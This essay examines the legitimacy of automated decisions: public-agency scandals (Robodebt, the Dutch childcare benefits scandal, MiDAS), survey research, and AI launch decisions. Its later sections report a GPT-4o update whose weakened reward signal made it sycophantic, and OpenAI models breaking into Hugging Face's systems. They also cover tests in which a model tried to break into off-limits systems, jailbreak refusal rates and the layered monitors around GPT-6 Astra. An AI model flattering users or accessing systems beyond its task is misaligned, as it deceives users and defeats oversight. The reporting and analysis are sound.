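Auditors need to know who belongs to a group to find out whether a system treats it worse. Amsterdam kept nationality out of its model but needed it for the audit. European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists the applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals for eight demographic groupings. This protected the applicants' privacy, but Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Totals also protect privacy less as groups get smaller. If a table shows that the city wrongly flagged both migrant mothers in a district, anyone who knows either woman learns that she was flagged.

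Measurement can itself be intrusive with chatbots. OpenAI's age prediction also uses the topics people discuss, and an adult wrongly classified as a minor has to send a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, to lift the restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). Someone who came to ChatGPT because it felt anonymous may prefer to keep the restrictions.

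The restrictions can also be too broad. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working to apply its stricter limits on information about violence and weapons to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their conversations show no violent intent. A pupil writing about a war could get a worse answer because of what a few others might do. Too many warnings can also make people ignore them. ChatGPT gave a crisis referral in reply to 27 of Common Sense Media's 30 messages about ADHD, though none of the messages warranted one.

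Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. That would prevent the failures the organisation found, but it would also take away a study aid and, for some teenagers, replies that the organisation's clinicians often judged sound. Teenagers who lie about their age would still have the adult version.

This problem is hardest with parental alerts. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who studies eating disorders, supports them because treatment that involves the family is among the most effective, but she acknowledges that some parents contribute to their child's difficulties. An alert could endanger a teenager with a violent father. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks OpenAI should have tried the alerts with a small group first and checked both whether the system flagged the right conversations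 and whether the teenagers were better off.

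## Surveys and public deliberation on acceptable use

A trial of parental alerts could show whether they help teenagers, but families might find the alerts unacceptable even if they work. To study such objections, researchers usually describe hypothetical decisions, change one detail at a time and ask people to rate each version.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a British city about automated decisions that all went against the person concerned, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion and a frozen bank account. The title comes from a participant who objected that a statistic ignored a man's actual ability. Others complained that nobody could negotiate with the system, or that one employee's poor performance was no reason to expect the same of another. A lower error rate would not answer these complaints,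 because they are about dignity. But some participants accepted a refusal if the applicant could have done something about it, such as asking for a smaller loan. One doubted that anyone could judge a computer fair or unfair when it only follows instructions.

The researchers then tested four styles of explanation online. The first listed how much each factor counted, the second stated how far each factor would have to change to reverse the decision, the third described a similar past case, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age or gender. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's top court suggested an explanation much like the second. Among 325 people who each saw a single style or no explanation, the style made little difference. Another 65 people saw all four styles for the same case and rated the similar past case worst, especially compared with the second style. But someone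 who has just been refused a loan usually sees only one explanation, so the larger group's result is probably closer to real life.

### Outcomes, reasons and appeals

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, measured how much such details matter. They ran nine online surveys in the United States, each with 384 to 538 people, who rated the legitimacy of company decisions from −100 to +100. These are some of the average ratings:

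| Description of the automated decision | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure mentioned | +33 | −4 |
| Appeal to a review board | +36 | +18 |
| Race was a factor | −34 | −44 |
| Race was a factor, with an appeal | −25 | −33 |

A bad outcome lowered the rating by 37 points, and an appeal halved that gap. However, the 22-point gain from an appeal after a bad outcome comes from comparing two separate surveys. In the survey that varied outcomes and procedures together, the average rating across good and bad outcomes was about 8 points higher with an appeal than when people were told only that a computer had decided.

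People rated a good outcome decided partly on race far below a bad outcome in which race played no part, and an appeal made up little of the drop in ratings. An organisation therefore can't expect an appeals process to make an improper reason acceptable. Whether a person or a computer made the decision mattered less. In the surveys that varied both outcomes and reasons, decisions by people had an average rating of −17 and decisions by computers −21.

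An average rating can also hide the value of an appeal. If 95% of people get a good outcome and an appeal raises the rating among the other 5% by 22 points, the overall average rises by only about one point. A company that tracked the average rating would therefore see little change if it abolished appeals.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, showed 929 people four situations in which an AI system shared out resources. Here too, whether the outcome was favourable was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system.

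Acceptance also depends on the kind of decision. When Martin and Waldman gave no other details, people rated automated decisions about jobs and insurance claims 47 points lower than those about adverts and music. In older US polling cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 56% of people found automated risk scores for parole unacceptable, and 57% said the same of automated résumé screening. In a 2018 experiment described in the same review, people judged humans and algorithms about equally fair at scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that people trusted algorithmic decisions about staff less and thought them less fair.

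### Explanations and human overseers

Laws and company policies often combine explanations, human oversight and a right to contest, so it is hard to tell which ones people value. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested each one separately by showing 267 people versions of a loan process with and without it. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a right to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight did either, and it may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased.

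In Martin and Waldman's surveys, hiring a professional to oversee the system scored 6 points below simple notice in one survey and about the same as notice in three others. Who the human is may matter more than having one. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest people thought that person was, which in turn affected how fair they found the decision. An agency that adds a reviewer to reassure the public should probably explain what that reviewer knows and can change.

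The evidence on explanations is mixed. Esch and colleagues compared low, moderate and high transparency and found evidence against an overall effect on people's views. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises a study in which giving people clear, individual reasons narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Both results could be right if people care more about why they were refused than about how the system works.

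### AI in government

People may also care whether citizens have any influence on public policy. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about wind turbine sites chosen either by politicians alone or by politicians with AI support. Respondents thought citizens had slightly more say when politicians decided alone. The researchers detected no difference in how respondents rated the fairness of the process or the quality of the result, and describing energy supply as a security threat did not measurably change this.

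Starke and Lünich found much the same in an earlier experiment on the EU budget. They also tested a budget set by AI alone, which people rated lower than the politicians' budget on citizens' influence, process and results.

Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. But there was little resistance to a specific case in which politicians stayed in charge, so answers to a general question about AI may not predict well how people will react to a particular tool.

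Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When AI handled routine work and brought clear benefits, trust in government rose from 3.2 to 3.7. But people's sense of lost control also rose, from 4.1 on a seven-point scale when officials did the work to about 4.5 with AI. When the description added that AI decisions might be hard to challenge, the sense of lost control reached 5.4 and trust fell below the level for human officials.

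Warnings about secrecy or about dependence on AI had similar effects. About two-thirds of people or slightly more wanted the state to use less AI after reading any of the three warnings. An agency could therefore get very different approval figures for the same tool by choosing what to mention. The results show that people dislike decisions they cannot challenge, but not how far an appeal would reassure them, because Wuttke and colleagues didn't describe an AI system with a working appeal.

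### Who people think should decide

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked who should have authority over AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulation and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked at the national or international level.

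People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They chose proposals that gave authority to government only about 3 points more often than those that gave it to companies, or roughly 51.5% against 48.5%. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US had a clear preference for government, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Overall, people also had no clear preference about AI in the workplace.

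Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens tend to prefer public governance to self-regulation. That is true on average, but a 3-point difference is weak evidence that the public rejects company control. When people rated each proposal separately, even the proposals that relied on companies scored above the midpoint. The survey also concerned rules for workplaces, policing and warfare, so it is only indirect evidence on whether a company should decide alone to launch a chatbot. To study that question, pollsters would have to ask who may approve or block a launch.

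Managers and professionals with high incomes and degrees put less weight on safety than other people did. Executives at AI companies belong to this group, so when they decide whether to release a system, they may misjudge how much risk the public would accept in return for faster progress.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have also asked members of the public to help write rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Participants suggested guidelines and voted on them. The four people who led the project then selected guidelines based on the votes, and grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

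*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that a research model Anthropic trained on the public's principles performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own. But *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet examined how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A good overall score therefore doesn't show that participants got the behaviour they voted for.

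The exercise had a small effect on a released product. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the project about respect for disability rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. Voters can choose to protect a minority, as they did here, but the method doesn't require them to.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar project with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. This is weaker agreement than it sounds if OpenAI compared the replies two at a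 time, because random rankings would then agree 50% of the time.

Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company planned to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Model Spec. It did not check with the participants that it had understood them correctly.

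OpenAI had a fair reason not to adopt everything, because participants judged each reply in isolation. Someone could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers later raised both problems when they opposed its erotic mode. A longer deliberation, in which participants heard from such experts and from adults who wanted the feature, would have tested public opinion better.

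Neither project gave participants a vote on whether to release a model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. That is an ambitious goal for a process in which company staff can reject any proposal.

### Approval, samples and power

Public approval does not give a company the right to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that theorists often confuse that right, or legitimacy, with approval, fairness, accuracy or efficiency. If 80% of people approve of a launch, the company still has to justify imposing the risk on the other 20%. Because people's ratings depend heavily on outcomes, a reckless release that happens to go well could look legitimate to most of them.

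Surveys also miss many of the people with the most at stake. At the rate OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would include only one or two with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's project required participants to read English, which excluded many speakers of the languages that the company's safety tests are least likely to cover. Most of the experiments recruited people online and asked them about someone else's loan or benefits, but people who have lost their own income might care much more about being able to appeal.

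An organisation can use consultation to shield itself from criticism without giving participants any power over the decision. If its staff choose the questions, interpret the answers and decide which proposals to adopt, it can cite a thousand participants in support of a decision they did not make. A survey does not authorise a decision as an election does, because respondents cannot remove decision-makers who ignore them.

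A modest consultation can find objections that experts miss. Suppose one person in 100 would think of a particular problem. A panel of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of 300 has a 95% chance. The group doesn't have to be representative, since one person is enough to raise the problem, but finding out how many people share the concern requires a more representative sample.

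Someone still has to notice participants' objections, because automated analysis can miss them. In OpenAI's project, a researcher inferred from the responses to one conversation that participants would want the model to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

An organisation can also hear an objection and proceed anyway, as Amsterdam did when it went ahead with its welfare fraud pilot after the Participation Council had called the project disproportionate. If the city had been required to answer the council in writing before the pilot, officials would still have made the decision, but they would have had to explain why catching a small number of fraudulent applications justified scoring everyone who applied.

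## Public agencies that automated decisions about people

Amsterdam cancelled its fraud model after a trial on about 1,600 applications. Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan ran comparable systems at full scale for years and demanded money from many people who didn't owe it. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules, while the Dutch system used machine learning, but only to score claims for risk.

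### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The department compared the wages people had reported each fortnight with the yearly figures their employers had sent to the tax office. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had made this comparison for years, but only to pick about 20,000 files a year for staff to check. An officer would contact the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department told recipients to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the yearly figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

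Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and earns nothing in the second half. She truthfully reports no income and receives benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income in each of those fortnights of

26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

If the benefit is $600 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 (rates invented for this example), someone earning $1,000 is entitled to only $200. The software concludes that she received $400 too much each time:

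13 × 400 = $5,200

A 10% penalty brings the bill to $5,720, although she owes nothing. Someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would get the same bill, because their yearly incomes are the same. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared such debts invalid where officials had only the tax figures and no evidence of a steady wage.

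Officials knew about this problem before launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required using actual fortnightly income. That November a policy director there called the method "flawed", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A brief to two ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March the version for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as part of a package the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

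Scott Morrison, then social services minister, could have stopped Robodebt. He had signed the February brief, and the Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal position had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that he had not acted corruptly, but that two officials had. One intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. Neither faces referral to prosecutors, partly because key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

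The department also had a warning in its own 2015 pilots, when only about 40% of people made contact. It rolled out the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging.

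Newspapers reported the false debts within months, and some people first heard of theirs from debt collectors. The Ombudsman investigated, but the Department of Social Services handed over its 2014 legal advice only when pressed, with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman was an outside check but relied on the department for its facts, and in April 2017 it reported that the system met the legal requirements. Ministers then defended the scheme by citing the report as proof against critics.

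Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, which ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging other recipients' income, which it could do more easily because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice also rejected averaging, but the advice was never finalised. The government gave way only after two people sued in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income.

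By then it had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each, and collected about $751 million. Some of them had been overpaid, but averaging could not show who or by how much. The government refunded the money, cancelled the unpaid debts and in 2021 settled a class action for $112 million. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered documents they had never seen. They alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

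The Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), and the judge wrote that many documented deaths were connected to Robodebt demands. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Claimants can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or submit evidence of greater harm. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

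The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice they depend on, and that agencies have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out both reforms. For automated decisions, the Royal Commission wanted a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation on the agency's website and rules that independent experts could inspect. It asked the government only to "consider" a new legal framework and an audit body, so the government could accept those recommendations without creating either.

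### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, used a model to score the risk of error in their applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticises the authority for using a self-learning algorithm, which changes how it works in response to data without a programmer writing each change. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and Dutch News's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that people without it got higher risk scores.

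A model trained on past checks can also make biased checking look like a real difference in risk. Suppose there are 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign applicants, and 5% of each group make mistakes. If staff check 1,000 Dutch files and 3,000 foreign ones, they will find about 50 mistakes among the Dutch files and 150 among the foreign ones. A model that treats every unchecked file as correct will rate foreign applicants as three times as risky.

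The model helps explain why some families came under suspicion, but the penalties resulted from the law and how officials applied it. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes an "all or nothing" approach to repayment. If a parent had received €12,000 and could not account for €600 of it, the authority could reclaim the full €12,000. Officials also acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk that some were law-abiding. Parents they judged guilty of malice or gross negligence could not repay in instalments. One mother of three received a bill for over €100,000, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database.

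The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality, so its report cannot show how much of the harm came from the model. Removing citizenship from the model's inputs would have made the selection fairer, but families it still selected would have faced the same penalty for a small mistake.

Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who didn't know the rules. Parliament could have written a hardship clause into the law, and the tax authority could have asked for repayment in proportion to the error. The courts could also have intervened, but they upheld the harsh approach until October 2019 and, in the inquiry's view, applied it more strictly than the law required. Judges had therefore supported this policy for years, unlike Robodebt, and a legal review might well have approved it.

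The National Ombudsman exposed the treatment of several hundred families in August 2017, but the government regarded it as an isolated case that it had already resolved. Reports in March 2020 showed that the problem was much wider. Politico reported in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) that the public learned of the self-learning algorithm only in 2019. Until then, parents could hardly challenge their risk scores because they didn't know the scores existed.

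Tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, were falsely accused of fraud, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Its response to the inquiry, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), included a lump-sum payment to parents and a wider compensation scheme. Some Dutch agencies have since become more open about the algorithms they use, as Amsterdam was with Smart Check.

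### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and applied fixed rules to decide whether a difference was fraud. One rule, which a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), spread a worker's wages for a quarter across all the weeks of that quarter, a method much like Robodebt's averaging.

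If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, MiDAS would assign them $500 in earnings for each of the 13 weeks. Their truthful report of no income would then look like concealment. If they received $300 a week in benefits, the supposed overpayment would be $2,400, and the state could add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $12,000.

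MiDAS also treated a mismatch as evidence of intent, although an honest mistake by the claimant or the employer could have caused it. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and could find fraud automatically if the claimant did not answer within ten days. Many people had stopped checking their accounts because they were no longer claiming benefits. The agency later reviewed 22,427 automated fraud findings and found that about 93% were wrong.

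Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud through MiDAS between 2013 and 2015, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state took money from their pay and tax refunds. One of them, Vela, described working 12 hours a day to make up for the deductions. Michigan has held no inquiry on the scale of Australia's, so much less is on record about what its officials knew before launch. The agency could have kept a person in charge of each fraud finding, and it stopped automating these findings in 2015.

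Michigan repaid the money it had taken but spent years resisting claims for damages, first arguing that the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let the case proceed, but only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). The ruling excluded people who had lost money earlier, even if they had also been falsely accused.

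In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that unemployment claimants could seek money for violations of their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that October. The ruling probably matters more than the settlement because, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*, people can now usually sue for compensation when a state officer violates their rights under the state constitution. An agency that releases a faulty system can therefore expect to pay compensation as well as refunds.

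### Why the errors lasted

Agencies in Australia and Michigan both treated a failure to reply as proof that a person owed money. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 300 owe money and 700 don't. If 40% of each group reply and the agency settles their cases correctly, 600 people remain, and 420 of them owe nothing. Billing all 600 would be wrong 70% of the time, the same error rate as billing all 1,000 without writing first. The letters help the people who answer them, but a failure to reply is evidence of debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't.

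Answering the letters could also be hard. Australia asked for wage records up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even someone who suspected a mistake might not know what to dispute.

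Removing people from the process was central to Robodebt's planned savings. The planners also assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches would reveal large debts, even though staff had already reviewed the most promising files. False debts counted towards the savings just as real ones did, so an official watching the totals would have mistaken the errors for success. The Dutch case shows that employing people is not enough, because officials there pursued parents in groups and had little scope to excuse honest mistakes.

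The agencies might have found the faults sooner if they had sorted complaints by cause. Correcting the file may be enough when a tribunal sets aside a debt because a pensioner's payslip was missing. But if the tribunal sets it aside because averaging cannot prove income, every other debt based on averaging is in doubt. An agency could decide before launch that if a tribunal rejects its method, it will suspend all similar decisions until it has appealed or changed the method.

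### Products people choose to use

These cases are poor predictors of the harm a chatbot will do. A chatbot user can usually switch to a competitor, and an AI company cannot dock her pay or take her tax refund. She also sees the chatbot's answer and may notice that it is wrong, whereas someone who received a Robodebt notice could not see how the department had calculated the debt.

These cases are more relevant when a product judges people. A job applicant doesn't choose the software an employer uses to screen her, and if it rejects her she may never learn why. If OpenAI's age prediction wrongly classifies an adult as a minor, the adult has to prove their age to lift the restrictions. The stakes are much lower than in a benefits case, but in both, the person affected has to correct someone else's mistake.

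A company is most likely to repeat what happened between the lawyers' warning and Cabinet's approval. A safety team might report that a model handles suicidal users badly, and a manager might leave that out of the summary for the executive who approves the launch. The Royal Commission's remedy would also work here. Every version of the proposal should include the unfavourable test results.

Outsiders could easily miss such an omission. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, and the new settlement is based partly on what they revealed about officials' knowledge.

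## Releases that AI companies regretted, restricted or cancelled

The people who approve a launch can also receive a warning and go ahead anyway. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company made the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

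In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Before each one, staff ran the candidate on test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that might not show up in the scores. Safety tests covered misuse and sensitive topics such as suicide, and a bad result could block a launch. OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. If the candidate passed, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. For models that might be dangerously capable, OpenAI added tests for severe risks and brought in red teams.

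The April candidate combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked like an improvement by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training uses to make some replies more likely than others. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

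An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, training favours honesty:

Honest: (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.71

Flattering: (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.62

If the ratings have half the weight, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, and training favours flattery. A signal that does no visible harm at first can therefore change the model's behaviour once something else weakens the main signal.

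OpenAI's April update generally scored well in tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Research on emotional reliance was under way but not yet part of that process. OpenAI gave the test scores and user results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

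The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff had recognised the problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call", but the testers' unease was weak evidence at the time. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious flaw is

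(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2)] ≈ 31%

That is probably too low to cancel an update, but high enough to justify another week of testing, especially for a personality change that nobody urgently needed.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce small changes. It had said little about this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Staff could now stop a launch without a failed test, but OpenAI did not say how strong their doubts would have to be.

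### Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, Anthropic found in testing that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release because that skill is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software and restricted its use to cybersecurity work.

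No written rule required this decision. A footnote in Anthropic's system card for the model, published on 7 April 2026, states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. The policy did require a risk analysis, in which the company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For new kinds of biological weapon, it expected the risk to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

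The conclusion about catastrophic risk was partly a judgement. The model had reached the top of the scale on many objectively scored tests, so staff relied more on trends, which are noisy, and on colleagues' opinions of its strengths and weaknesses. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure, but warned that the model's rare misbehaviour was more worrying because the model was so capable. Staff began using the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first such review the company had held.

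Anthropic put its tests of user wellbeing and political bias in an appendix, reasoning that they mattered less because the restriction meant so few people would use the model. That is reasonable for the partners' own staff. But the people most exposed to the decision depended on vulnerable software and would never use the model. Anthropic decided which organisations could start repairing that software early, and everyone else had to wait for their suppliers to fix it.

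Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, did not get access but still thought the restriction "a reasonable trade-off" because it gave trusted teams time to get ahead of attackers. He quotes Anthropic's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and eventually let users work safely with models as capable as Mythos.

Anthropic offers one model in two versions, according to mythos.one's user guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Claude Fable 5.1, on general release since 1 September, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to an Opus model. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for vetted organisations. Most people can therefore use the model, but Anthropic now has to rely on filters to prevent misuse, where it previously restricted who had access.

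### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks. A model is Critical under its Preparedness Framework if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

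OpenAI first ran GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100%, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

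By then the company had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It used the pause to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs until it had stricter requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns.

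The safeguards had to deal with criminals who used the model and with the model itself taking actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests disguised with jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into off-limits systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | — | About half as often as Sol |

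A refusal rate of 91.5% sounds reassuring until one considers an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

OpenAI therefore does not rely on refusals alone. Separate filters check requests, the model behaves more strictly for accounts that look risky, and monitors can stop a task that seems unauthorised. If those layers caught 90% of the attempts that got past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each failure, so the true figure could be higher.

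The second row of the table comes from a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave each model very hard or impossible hacking exercises, with normal safeguards switched off, and left a tempting route into the surrounding security systems. Astra never took that route, but if there were only 100 such tests, it could plausibly still do so 3% of the time.

OpenAI warned users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If a business is using the model through the API, the task stops. Being able to review the action lets a wrongly flagged user correct the mistake quickly, which is much closer to due process than an unexplained refusal.

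OpenAI further limited the most dangerous abilities. It gave advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version can still do some defensive work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

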